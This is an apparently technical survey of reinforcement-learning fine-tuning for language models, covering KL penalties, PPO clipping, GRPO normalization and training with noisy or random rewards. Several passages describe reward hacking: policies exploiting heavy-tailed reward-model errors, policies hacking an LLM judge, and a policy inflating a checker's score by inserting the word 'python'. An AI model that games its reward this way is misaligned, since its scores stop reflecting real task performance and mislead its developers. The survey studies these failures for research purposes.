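*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty cannot protect the true reward at all in some cases where rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

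Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus an error, and the chance of an error above $t$ under the reference policy is $t^{-2}$ for $t\ge1$. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a million responses. A policy that gives such responses 1 percent of the time has a KL divergence of

$$0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{10^{-6}}+0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{1-10^{-6}}\approx0.08$$

KL divergence is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. With a divergence of 0.08 nats, the policy adds at least 10 to its average proxy reward. Errors above 1,000,000 are a million times rarer than the errors behind this gain, but moving 1 percent of the probability onto them adds 10,000 with a divergence of only 0.22 nats. The policy can also add 10 with a divergence of about 0.00015 nats, by producing errors above 1,000,000 only once in 100,000 responses. Using even larger and rarer errors can make the divergence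 needed for the same gain arbitrarily small.

This does not work when the error is Gaussian. If the error has a standard deviation of 1, moving 1 percent of the probability onto errors above 1,000 requires a KL divergence of about 5,000 nats. Shifting the whole distribution raises the average error by 10 with the smallest possible divergence, which is 50 nats. A divergence of 0.08 nats can raise the average error by at most 0.4.

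In the heavy-tailed case, some policies have an enormous proxy reward but are almost identical to the reference policy. If the true reward has light tails, a policy this close to the reference can hardly improve it. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty enough makes the optimal policy's true reward arbitrarily high.

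The negative theorem proves that bad policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Real reward models also may not satisfy its condition. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found scores that mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models, Starling 7B, would overrate. A policy that used the best sequence they found 1 percent of the time would have had a KL divergence of 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. They conclude that KL regularization alone cannot explain why RLHF works despite faulty rewards, because the penalty's protection depends on how the reward errors are distributed.

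The positive theorem requires errors to be light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption is probably false. Light tails are therefore not enough for safety in practice, as the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B shows. Its rewards could not go above 9, so there was no heavy tail to exploit, but the policies still hacked the judge.

### Remedies aimed at the reward error

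If the chi-squared divergence controls how much reward errors can grow, a penalty could use it instead of the KL divergence, as *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proposes. Write $\varepsilon$ for the reward model's typical error on its training data. For any $\beta>0$,

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{1+\chi^2}\;\le\;\beta\,(1+\chi^2)+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\beta}$$

The left side is the most that the reward model can mislead the policy on average. Subtracting a penalty of $\beta\chi^2$ from the reward covers all but a fixed amount of this error, $\beta+\varepsilon^2/(4\beta)$, however far the policy moves. The KL divergence can't replace $\chi^2$ here, because it may stay near 1 while $\chi^2$ reaches 10,000. In the heavy-tailed example, raising the proxy by 10 takes less and less KL divergence as the policy moves further into the tail, but the chi-squared divergence stays near 100.

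This guarantee assumes that the reference policy generated the preference data, as *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) points out. Many datasets violate this assumption. The responses in UltraFeedback, for example, came from a pool of other models, including GPT-4. If the reference policy often produces a kind of response that the dataset lacks, the penalty will not discourage it, even though the reward model has had little training on it.

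Barla and colleagues instead train several DPO policies on separate parts of the data and favour responses to which all of them assign high probability. Disagreement among the policies shows where the data provide little guidance, and measuring it does not require knowing where the data came from. Their proof covers only small problems in which each probability can be adjusted separately, but they report improvements over DPO in language models of 7 to 34 billion parameters.

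Too much caution can also hurt. Wang and colleagues tested a method that maximizes a policy's reward under the worst plausible errors. Its best gold reward was 0.79 above the starting policy, while plain PPO reached 1.20 and GRPO 1.27. Their own method minimizes regret, the gap in reward between the policy and the best one for the same plausible errors. Without a KL penalty, it reached 1.43 at a KL divergence of 32 nats, and GRPO did worse at every KL divergence. The rationale for the KL penalty implies that such an improvement is possible, but Gao and colleagues did not find it. The test used a policy of only half a billion parameters.

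Another remedy keeps the penalty but regularly replaces the reference policy with the current one. Ackermann and colleagues tested these reference resets on a summarization task, using GRPO and four models. Win rates rose by 8 to 16 points for three models and fell by half a point for the fourth.

The optimum of the objective cannot explain this gain. Each round multiplies the policy's probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$, so the optimum after two rounds is the same as after one round with half the penalty. If only the optimum mattered, a weaker penalty would work just as well. Ackermann and colleagues tried a range of weaker penalties, and none worked as well as the resets.

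They attribute the gain to flatter solutions. In their view, reward hacking often exploits sharp peaks in the proxy reward, where small changes to a response cause large changes in its score, and long training between resets tends to lead the policy to flatter regions. Gradient regularization favors these regions directly by penalizing the size of the policy's gradient. It beat the KL penalty in every row of the table.

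Ackermann and colleagues measured the mediator as well as the result. In a training run with resets, the gradient, the sharpness of the solution and the reward model's error fell together. The formal argument is less secure because it assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise and a true reward that changes smoothly. Text is discrete, and changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong. They also acknowledge that a proxy might have flat regions where it is wrong, and that gradient regularization would then lead the policy to them.

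### The penalty as Bayesian updating

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, offer an explanation of the penalty that does not depend on errors in the reward. Without a penalty, the best policy gives only the highest-scoring response, or several if they tie. We would not want a language model to do this even if the reward were perfect, because it would lose the variety of the original model's responses, a problem they call distribution collapse.

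With a penalty, the exact solution has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior belief and the factor $\exp(r/\beta)$ as the evidence. The RLHF objective for any policy $\pi$ can be rewritten as

$$\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

where $\pi^*$ is the updated distribution. In the earlier two-response example with $\beta=1$, $\ln Z$ is 0.620. The policy that gave A a probability of 0.9 is 0.088 nats away from $\pi^*$, and the difference is 0.532, the value we found before. Maximizing the objective therefore means approximating a Bayesian update. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that a strong penalty makes this update modest.

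The equivalence also lets us approximate $\pi^*$ without training, for example by generating many responses and filtering them. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) builds on this to imitate reinforcement learning in black-box agents.

The Bayesian account is harder to test as an explanation of RLHF's success. Its objective and the original are the same formula, so the trained model's quality cannot favour either interpretation. Korbak and colleagues instead point out that reinforcement learning without the penalty has produced repetitive, less fluent text in many tasks, and that some methods that minimize a divergence without reinforcement learning work about as well as RLHF. These observations are reasonable evidence that the penalty preserves variety and fluency. But the account gives no reason to expect protection against reward hacking, since a correct Bayesian update on false evidence still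 leads to a false conclusion. Korbak and colleagues admit that it also offers little guidance on settings such as $\beta$.

### Keeping what the model already knew

A policy that stays close to the reference may also keep abilities that the reward does not measure. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that online reinforcement learning preserves such abilities even without a KL penalty. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry or software tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO without the penalty. At similar performance on the new task, the GRPO models scored much better on six unrelated benchmarks than the supervised fine-tuning models.

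To find out why, they trained a small network to tell whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. Many answers could be correct, since any even digit counted for an even image. Supervised training used one arbitrary choice of correct labels. Reinforcement learning strengthened the correct answers the network already gave, so it changed the network less. How much the network forgot of an earlier task, recognizing clothes, depended on its KL divergence from the original network, measured on the new task. One curve fitted both training methods and accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting. In the language models, a similar curve accounted for 71 percent. Shenfeld and colleagues used the forward KL, whereas the RLHF penalty uses the reverse.

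Shenfeld and colleagues then tested whether distance matters and the training method does not. If so, supervised training on the correct labels closest to the network's own answers should cause even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, and it did. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because they changed the distance directly, and nothing about supervised training itself would lead us to expect the result.

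However, online sampling doesn't always keep the policy close enough. In *CARE-RFT*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained the base version of a Qwen 2.5 model of the same size on mathematics, using GRPO with and without a reverse KL penalty. They also measured calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, where confidence was the share of ten sampled answers that agreed.

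| | MATH accuracy | TruthfulQA accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.125 |
| GRPO without KL penalty | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.21 |

Removing the penalty doubled the gain in mathematics, but the model became much worse at factual questions, and its confidence became a much poorer guide to whether its answers were right. The reward measured only the answers to mathematics problems, so the decline is a loss of existing abilities and not a failure to predict the reward. TruthfulQA was also among the six benchmarks on which GRPO models kept most of their performance in the earlier study, which started from an instruction-tuned model and used different training data. Either difference might explain the conflicting results.

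Li and colleagues attribute the smaller gain in mathematics to the shape of the penalty. The reverse KL penalty can grow without limit for a token that the reference policy almost never uses, which discourages new ways of reasoning. They replace the reference in the formula with a mixture of the reference and the current policy. This limits the penalty for making a token more likely, but not the resistance to making it less likely. They report that the change keeps the full gain in mathematics and restores calibration and factual accuracy to about the base model's level.

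The KL penalty's best-supported function is to limit how much the model changes. This can stop a run before reward hacking goes too far, and it helps preserve variety, factual knowledge and calibration. There is much weaker evidence that the penalty produces more true reward at a given distance from the starting model. An engineer who raises $\beta$ when hacking appears should expect roughly the same result as stopping training earlier, unless careful tuning finds something better.

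Whether to keep the KL penalty when training a reasoning model depends on what else the model must do. Ackermann and colleagues note that the recipes for GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the penalty, while Kimi's kept it for stability. In their experiments with a fixed rule, the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points and made almost no difference to the larger one. A developer who looks only at mathematics scores would remove the penalty, but those scores don't measure whether the model has become less truthful.

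## What PPO and GRPO compute: KL estimates, clipping and normalization

Code that implements the KL penalty may compute a different gradient from that of the penalty itself. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) reports this mistake in a number of open-source projects and papers. Clipping and reward normalization, two other main parts of PPO and GRPO, have similar mismatches between the derivation and the code.

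### Two estimates of the KL divergence

Programs estimate the KL divergence from the tokens that the policy generates. Let $u$ be the reference policy's probability of a generated token divided by the policy's own. The two most common estimates are

$$k_1=-\ln u,\qquad k_3=u-1-\ln u$$

The earlier estimates, 0.59 for response A and −1.61 for response B, were values of $k_1$. The corresponding values of $k_3$ are 0.14 and 2.39. Over many draws, $k_1$ and $k_3$ both average 0.368, the true divergence, so both are unbiased. Programmers often prefer $k_3$ because it is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample.

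The KL estimate can go in the reward or the loss. InstructGPT's version of PPO subtracts it from the reward and treats it as a constant. GRPO adds it to the loss, so the gradient includes the estimate's derivative.

### Why an unbiased estimate can have a biased gradient

Training needs the gradient of the average, and the policy affects that average in two ways. A change in the policy changes the estimate for each response, and it also changes how often each response appears. By the product rule, for any estimate $k$,

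$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[k]=\mathbb{E}[\nabla k]+\mathbb{E}[k\,\nabla\ln\pi]$$

Putting the KL estimate in the loss gives only the first term of the gradient, and putting it in the reward gives only the second. Either term alone may differ from the true gradient.

Take a policy with two responses and one adjustable number, the logit $\theta$, so that A has a probability of $\sigma(\theta)$. If A and B are equally likely, $\nabla\ln\pi$ is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. If the reference gives them 0.9 and 0.1, then $k_1$ is −0.588 for A and 1.609 for B. With $k_1$ in the reward, the average gradient is

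$$0.5\,(-0.588)(0.5)+0.5\,(1.609)(-0.5)=-0.549$$

This is the true gradient of the reverse KL. Training moves against the gradient of a penalty, so the negative sign makes A more likely and brings the policy closer to the reference. The table also shows the other versions and a second case, in which the policy has almost stopped producing B.

| Penalty | Policy (0.5, 0.5), reference (0.9, 0.1) | Policy (0.99, 0.01), reference (0.5, 0.5) |
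|---|---|---|
| True reverse KL | −0.549 | +0.045 |
| $k_1$ in the reward | −0.549 | +0.045 |
| $k_1$ in the loss | 0 | 0 |
| $k_3$ in the loss | −0.400 | +0.490 |
| $k_3$ in the reward | −0.149 | −0.445 |

With $k_1$ in the loss, the average gradient is always zero. Probabilities sum to one, so the gains and losses in probability cancel, and the penalty only adds noise. With $k_3$ in the loss, the average gradient is that of the forward KL. In both columns, the two $k_3$ entries add up to the true gradient, as the product rule requires.

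With $k_3$ in the reward, the second column has the wrong sign. B is now 50 times less likely than under the reference, so the update should make it more likely. But B's $k_3$ is 45, and subtracting that from its reward makes B even less likely, which increases the penalty further. As B's probability approaches zero, the gradient approaches −0.5, so the updates keep pushing the policy away from the reference.

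A biased estimate can also have the right gradient. Half the squared log-ratio, known as $k_2$, averages 0.734 in the first case, where the true divergence is 0.511. But with $k_2$ in the loss, the gradient is exactly −0.549, the correct value, and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that $k_2$ gives the correct gradient in general for a single token. The training library verl can report the value of $k_3$ while training with the gradient of $k_2$.

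Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* that an early token affects the divergence later in the response, because it changes which tokens can sensibly follow. A penalty in the loss misses this effect because it treats each token separately, so even $k_2$ has the right gradient only for each token given the text before it.

### Training with each version

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tried all four ways of placing $k_1$ or $k_3$ in the reward or the loss. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics, with $\beta$ between 0.05 and 1.

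- Training with $k_1$ in the reward was stable.
- With $k_1$ in the loss, both models became unstable at some values of $\beta$. Where training remained stable, the scores resembled those of runs without a penalty, as a zero average gradient predicts.
- Training with $k_3$ in the loss was stable.
- With $k_3$ in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every value of $\beta$.

A further experiment tested the product rule more directly by putting $k_3$ in both the reward and the loss. If the rule explains these results, this combination should work, even though $k_3$ in the reward alone leads to collapse. With Qwen and $\beta=0.1$, it scored highest of all versions on questions outside mathematics. Every version with an unbiased gradient also beat $k_3$ in the loss alone.

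Of the two stable versions, $k_1$ in the reward scored higher than $k_3$ in the loss. With Qwen at $\beta=0.05$, the average relative gains were 6 percent on mathematics and 19 percent on college science questions. With Llama, they were 16 and 4 percent. Shah and colleagues recommend unbiased gradients as the default, but they could not explain the difference in performance. They found that the policy trained with $k_3$ in the loss had a lower forward KL from the reference, which is what the gradient of $k_3$ minimizes.

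The same $\beta$ may simply be a stronger penalty when $k_3$ is in the loss. In the second column of the table, the gradient of $k_3$ is more than ten times the true gradient. Scores fell as $\beta$ rose under both stable versions, and training without a penalty did best in a separate experiment on predicting the inputs and outputs of code. Some of the advantage of $k_1$ may therefore come from a weaker pull towards the reference. Comparing policies at equal distances from the reference would help separate the two explanations.

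### Why GRPO's biased penalty is stable

*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) also finds that GRPO's penalty has the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. Vojnovic and Yun call this the "reverse" KL, but Shah and colleagues, like most others, call it the forward KL and use "reverse" for the divergence in the RLHF objective.

The forward KL is a sensible penalty because it is zero only when the policy matches the reference, and in the two-response example its gradient always points back towards the reference. Its gradient is also close to that of the reverse KL when the policy is close to the reference. If the policy gives A a probability of 0.55 and the reference gives it 0.5, the gradient is 0.0497 for the reverse KL and 0.0500 for the forward KL. Shah and colleagues were surprised that the biased version trained stably, and they offer the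 forward KL as a possible explanation.

The choice matters more when the policy is further from the reference. In the earlier example with rewards of 1 and 0, equal reference probabilities and $\beta=0.1$, the best policy gives B a probability of 0.005 percent under the reverse KL and 4.8 percent under the forward KL. A developer who works out $\beta$ from the RLHF formula and then uses GRPO's penalty will get a different policy from the one the formula describes.

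The gradient can also be very noisy. In the second column of the table, the gradient from $k_3$ in the loss averages 0.49, but it is 0.005 when A is drawn and 48.5 when B is drawn. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), from the company that introduced GRPO, attributes unstable training to such extreme weights. DeepSeek now multiplies $k_3$ by the current policy's probability of the token divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. This ratio starts at 1, so it doesn't change the penalty's value at first, but its gradient supplies the missing term of the product rule for each token. DeepSeek made several other changes at the same time, so the model's overall performance does not show how much this correction helped.

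The stability of $k_3$ in the loss also depends on applying it to one token at a time. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) studies diffusion language models, which don't generate text strictly from left to right, and computes a single ratio for the whole response. There, $k_3$ in the loss caused severe instability and spikes in the gradient, while $k_2$ trained smoothly. A ratio of 1.05 on each of 200 tokens multiplies to about 17,000 for the whole response, and $k_3$ includes that ratio directly, whereas $k_2$ uses only its logarithm.

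### The trust region behind PPO's clipping

The KL penalty keeps the policy near a fixed reference, while clipping is meant to keep it near the policy that generated the latest batch of responses. The argument for clipping comes from trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which PPO was designed to simplify.

Both algorithms reuse data from an old policy $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ by weighting each action with the ratio $\rho=\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$. The weighted data predict the new policy's reward well only if the two policies are similar, because a policy that acts differently also ends up in different situations. *Simple Policy Optimization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) states this as a guarantee that the true improvement in reward is at least the improvement predicted by the weighted data, minus a constant times the average of $|\rho-1|$. The policies close enough to $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$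 for the prediction to be trusted form the trust region.

TRPO limits the average KL divergence between successive policies, which takes expensive calculations. PPO instead maximizes the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where $A$ is the advantage and $\varepsilon$ is typically 0.2. If an action has a positive advantage, raising its ratio above 1.2 brings no further gain, so the action's gradient becomes zero.

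The ratio can still exceed 1.2, even though the gradient beyond that point is zero. On the first step after sampling, every ratio is exactly 1, so clipping does not limit the size of the step. If that step takes a ratio to 1.5, clipping then removes the gradient for that action but does not pull the ratio back. Updates for other actions can push it further because they change the same parameters. Xie and colleagues cite earlier work in which ratios reached 40.

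Keeping the ratio of one sampled action within bounds does not limit the KL divergence either. Suppose the old policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the new policy gives them 0.5, 0.499999 and 0.000001. The first action's ratio is 1, but the divergence of the old policy from the new one is 2.9 nats, and it grows without limit as the new policy's third probability approaches zero. A large batch would normally include the other actions, so this extreme case should be less common in practice.

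### Nine details in the code

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues asked in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020) whether clipping explained PPO's advantage over TRPO. They listed nine details in OpenAI's standard PPO code that the PPO paper had left out or barely mentioned. The code scaled and clipped the rewards, normalized and clipped the observations, and clipped the updates to the value network, which predicts future rewards. It also used orthogonal initialization and tanh activations, lowered the learning rate during training, and limited the size of the gradient.

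They first trained simulated walking robots with every combination of four of these details. Reward scaling, the starting parameters and the falling learning rate each had a large effect. They then compared PPO and TRPO, each with and without the details, and also tested PPO with the details but no clipping. The table gives the average total reward on three tasks.

| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
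|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without the details | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without the details | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO with the details, no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

On Hopper, the details improved PPO by 17 percent and TRPO by 21 percent. Without them, PPO was slightly worse than TRPO on Walker2d and only a little better on the other two tasks. PPO with the details but no clipping also averaged higher on every task than PPO with clipping but no details. Someone comparing the published algorithms would therefore have attributed gains to clipping that came mostly from the details.

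Engstrom and colleagues add that the choice between PPO and TRPO does not seem to matter much once both have the details. The table does not fully support this, since TRPO did clearly better on Humanoid and PPO did clearly better on Walker2d. Removing clipping also lowered the Walker2d score by 425 points, even though the researchers had searched for the best combination of details for the unclipped version. That drop is larger than the uncertainty in the averages can explain, so clipping may help on some tasks.

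Engstrom and colleagues also measured the mediator, update size. On Humanoid, the largest ratios repeatedly exceeded PPO's limit, with or without the details. The average KL divergence between successive policies still stayed small in well-tuned runs. It rose throughout training without the details, but with them it peaked halfway through and then fell.

A few large ratios are consistent with the trust region argument, because its guarantee depends on the average change. But the results cast doubt on the claim that clipping is what keeps the average small. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that how the optimizer takes its steps matters more, which would also explain why PPO is so sensitive to the learning rate.

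Xie and colleagues replaced clipping with a quadratic penalty that pulls a ratio back once it passes the limit. They report that this controls ratios much better and outperforms PPO, especially with large networks. Their results support the idea that small updates help, but suggest that clipping is a poor way to get them. The experiments used games and simulated robots, not language models.

### Clipping in language models

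Clipping can matter only when the training data come from a policy that differs from the current one. If a program takes only one training step on each batch of responses, the two policies are the same, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. Shah and colleagues' main experiments worked this way, so clipping cannot explain the stable runs among them.

This is common in large training runs. To save time, DeepSeek generates a large batch of responses and takes several training steps on it. The software that generates the responses may also assign slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model. DeepSeek-V3.2's training kept clipping but also left a whole response out of the policy update if it scored below its group's average and its tokens had, on average, become much less likely since it was generated. Clipping acts on single tokens, so without this rule the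 program would keep training on the response's other tokens. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that the rule stabilized some kinds of training that were unstable with clipping alone.

A KL penalty can also help with stale data. Shah and colleagues trained models on responses from older versions of the policy, as many large systems do to avoid waiting. Training was unstable without a penalty, and both $k_1$ in the reward and $k_3$ in the loss made it more stable. An exact checker supplied the rewards, so the penalty did not help by preventing reward hacking.

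### GRPO's two divisions

GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and weights every token of response $i$ by

$$\frac{1}{|o_i|}\cdot\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

where $R_i$ is the response's reward, $|o_i|$ is its length in tokens, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Subtracting the mean is a standard way to reduce noise. The derivation of the policy gradient does not call for either division, and Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that both bias training.

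GRPO divides each answer's loss by the answer's length in tokens. Suppose two wrong answites both have an advantage of −1, and one has 100 tokens while the other has 1,000. Each token has a weight of −0.01 in the short answer and −0.001 in the long one, so training discourages the long answer less. Among correct answers, each token in a short answer gets a larger push upwards than each token in a long one. The policy should therefore learn to write shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones.

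GRPO divides each answer's weight by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Suppose a group has eight answers, each with a reward of 1 or 0. If four are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the division doubles every weight. If one or seven are correct, the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the division roughly triples every weight. Very easy and very hard problems therefore count for more relative to problems of medium difficulty.

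*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) estimates this effect on 215,608 mathematics problems, measuring difficulty by how often Llama-3.1-8B solves each one. The division raises the share of the gradient that goes to problems of extreme difficulty from 13.9 to 24.7 percent and lowers the share for problems of medium difficulty from 22.8 to 17.5 percent.

Whether this second effect is a fault depends on what the developer wants. Yao and colleagues show that, in large groups, dividing by the standard deviation is equivalent to maximizing $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the probability $p$ of a correct answer. Improving from 1 to 2 percent then counts about four times as much as improving from 50 to 51 percent. A developer might well want extra weight on hard problems, but improving from 98 to 99 percent also counts about four times as much, which is harder to justify.

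The division also discards the size of the reward differences. Vojnovic and Yun derive the policy at which GRPO would settle on a question with two possible answers, ignoring clipping. In large groups with $\beta=0.04$, the default in one popular library when they wrote, the better answer gets a probability of at least 99.8 percent, however small its reward advantage and however rarely the reference policy gave it. Suppose the reference policy gives the better answer 1 percent of the time and its reward is only 0.01 higher. The RLHF objective would raise its probability to about 1.3 percent, whereas GRPO would raise it to 99.8 percent. This matters less when a checker returns only 0 or 1, but a learned reward model often gives nearly equal scores to responses of similar quality.

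### What happened without the divisions

Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". This change stopped wrong answers from getting steadily longer during training, while reasoning performance stayed about the same. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with their full recipe scored 43.3 percent on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, but that score also depended on the starting model, the prompt format and the choice of problems.

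DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning first, wrote longer responses as training went on. Liu and colleagues argue that the length bias may have contributed to this growth, which many people took as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work. They also found that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's starting model already wrote phrases such as "wait" and "Aha", and that responses containing more self-reflection were not necessarily more accurate.

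*RL in Name Only?* (2025) found related evidence with a simpler training method, which led to longer outputs when it used both correct and incorrect responses than when it used only correct ones. But the bias doesn't explain every difference between training on only correct responses and training on only incorrect ones. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared the two and found the same pattern in performance with ordinary GRPO and with the version that removes the bias.

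Division by length was common before GRPO. Liu and colleagues checked several popular open-source versions of PPO for language models, and all of them divided by response length, although PPO's objective does not. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining. Pretraining code packs text into blocks of equal length, so averaging over a block divides everything by the same number and changes nothing important. In reinforcement learning, responses differ in length, so dividing by length changes what the model learns.

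DeepSeek has since adopted half of the correction. The DeepSeek-V3.2 objective subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, but it still divides by response length. The rewards for reasoning tasks include a separate length penalty, which may counteract some of the resulting bias.

### Penalties that pass through the normalization

Shah and colleagues got their best mathematics scores with $k_1$ in the reward. When Yao and colleagues put the KL penalty in the reward under GRPO, training collapsed in all three models they tried. The two studies used different models and data, and only Yao and colleagues' method divided by the group's standard deviation.

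Suppose a model answers a problem correctly four times, and the KL penalties on the four responses are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. Without the penalties, all four advantages are zero and the group has no effect. With the penalties, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, which are as large as the advantages of right and wrong answers on another problem. Making $\beta$ a thousand times smaller would leave these numbers almost unchanged, so the developer can no longer use it to control the strength of the penalty.

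Yao and colleagues predict trouble for a similar reason, since the division rescales the penalty by an amount that varies between prompts. Repeating their runs without the division would show whether it caused the collapse. Their method, FRPO, calculates the advantage from correctness alone and then, for each token, subtracts a penalty for the log-ratios of that token and all later ones. The table gives the percentage chance that at least one of 16 answers is correct, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

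| Training | 1.7B | 4B | 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no penalty | 49.5 | 59.1 | 64.6 |
| GRPO, penalty in the loss | 50.9 | 68.3 | 61.8 |
| GRPO, penalty in the reward | collapsed | collapsed | collapsed |
| FRPO | 52.2 | 66.6 | 72.6 |

FRPO follows the derivation most closely and scored far higher than the other methods with the largest model. With the 4-billion-parameter model, however, the ordinary penalty in the loss scored nearly two points higher than FRPO, even though it ignores each token's effect on the rest of the response.

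## Reasoning gains from random and wrong rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is meant to teach correct reasoning by rewarding correct answers. The checker tests only the final answer, but sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does, so the reward should make sound reasoning more common. By this argument, a model should learn more slowly when the reward is less correlated with correctness, and should not learn at all when the two are uncorrelated.

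### What a faulty checker should do

Real checkers make mistakes. One may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2", and another may accept a faulty program because its tests miss the bug. Let $\rho^+$ be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the checker rewards, and $\rho^-$ the false-negative rate, the share of correct answers that it rejects. A correct answer then earns $1-\rho^-$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$. The difference is

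$$J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

GRPO compares rewards within a group, so anything that raises them all equally cancels out. Rewards can therefore favour correct answers only through $J$, the share of correct answers rewarded minus the share of wrong answers rewarded. A perfect checker has a $J$ of 1, and flipping 40 percent of its verdicts reduces $J$ to 0.2. A coin flip has a $J$ of 0, and a checker that is always wrong has a $J$ of −1. The theory, as *Checking the Checkers* summarizes it, predicts learning at a speed proportional to $J$ when $J$ is positive, drift with no consistent direction when it is zero, and collapse when it is negative.

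GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which somewhat changes how much flipped verdicts shrink the gap between the advantages of correct and wrong answers. If the model solves a problem 10 percent of the time, flipping 40 percent of the verdicts shrinks the gap to 12 percent of its clean size, compared with 20 percent without the division.

Some experiments fit the theory well. *Checking the Checkers* describes one in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40 percent of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems, still rose from 4.8 to 72.0 percent, compared with 75.9 percent with clean rewards. When the rewards were reversed on half of the questions, the model learned nothing.

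But in the same experiment, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30 percent of the questions had reversed rewards, even though $J$ was 0.4, twice as high as in the successful Qwen run. The kind of error also matters. In a programming experiment with $J$ at 0.3, training with a checker that mostly rejected correct programs led to a score of 16.0, and training with one that mostly accepted wrong programs led to 14.6, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards.

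The theory fails badly when the policy can learn to cause the checker's errors. In a set of arithmetic tasks, a checker that also rewarded any response containing the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6 to 0.6 percent. If 1 percent of wrong answers contain the word at first, $J$ is 0.99, which predicts almost normal learning. But the formula assumes that errors are random given whether an answer is correct, and here the policy can raise the false-positive rate by using the word more often.

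### Gains from rewards without information

Shao and colleagues tested the case where $J$ is zero, as well as rewards that favour wrong answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO without a KL penalty and varied only the reward. Before training, the model scored 49.4 percent on MATH-500.

| A response earns a reward if | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| its answer matches the model's most common answer | 27.1 |
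| its answer matches a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| a coin flip comes up heads | 21.4 |
| it puts an answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The wrong-answer reward contradicts the noise theory more sharply than the coin flip does. It never rewards a correct answer and sometimes rewards a wrong one, so $J$ is negative and the model should get worse. Shao and colleagues suggest two reasons it may have helped anyway, neither of which applies to the coin flip: many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so the reward still favoured mostly sound reasoning, and the model had to give a readable answer to earn it.

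The model gained 15 to 20 points when the chance of a reward was set to values from 0.1 to 70 percent. When the chance was zero, the model did not change because every advantage was zero.

Few other models behaved like this. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little from random and wrong rewards, or got worse. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, most of the benefit disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's release. Correct rewards clearly did better there, while the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

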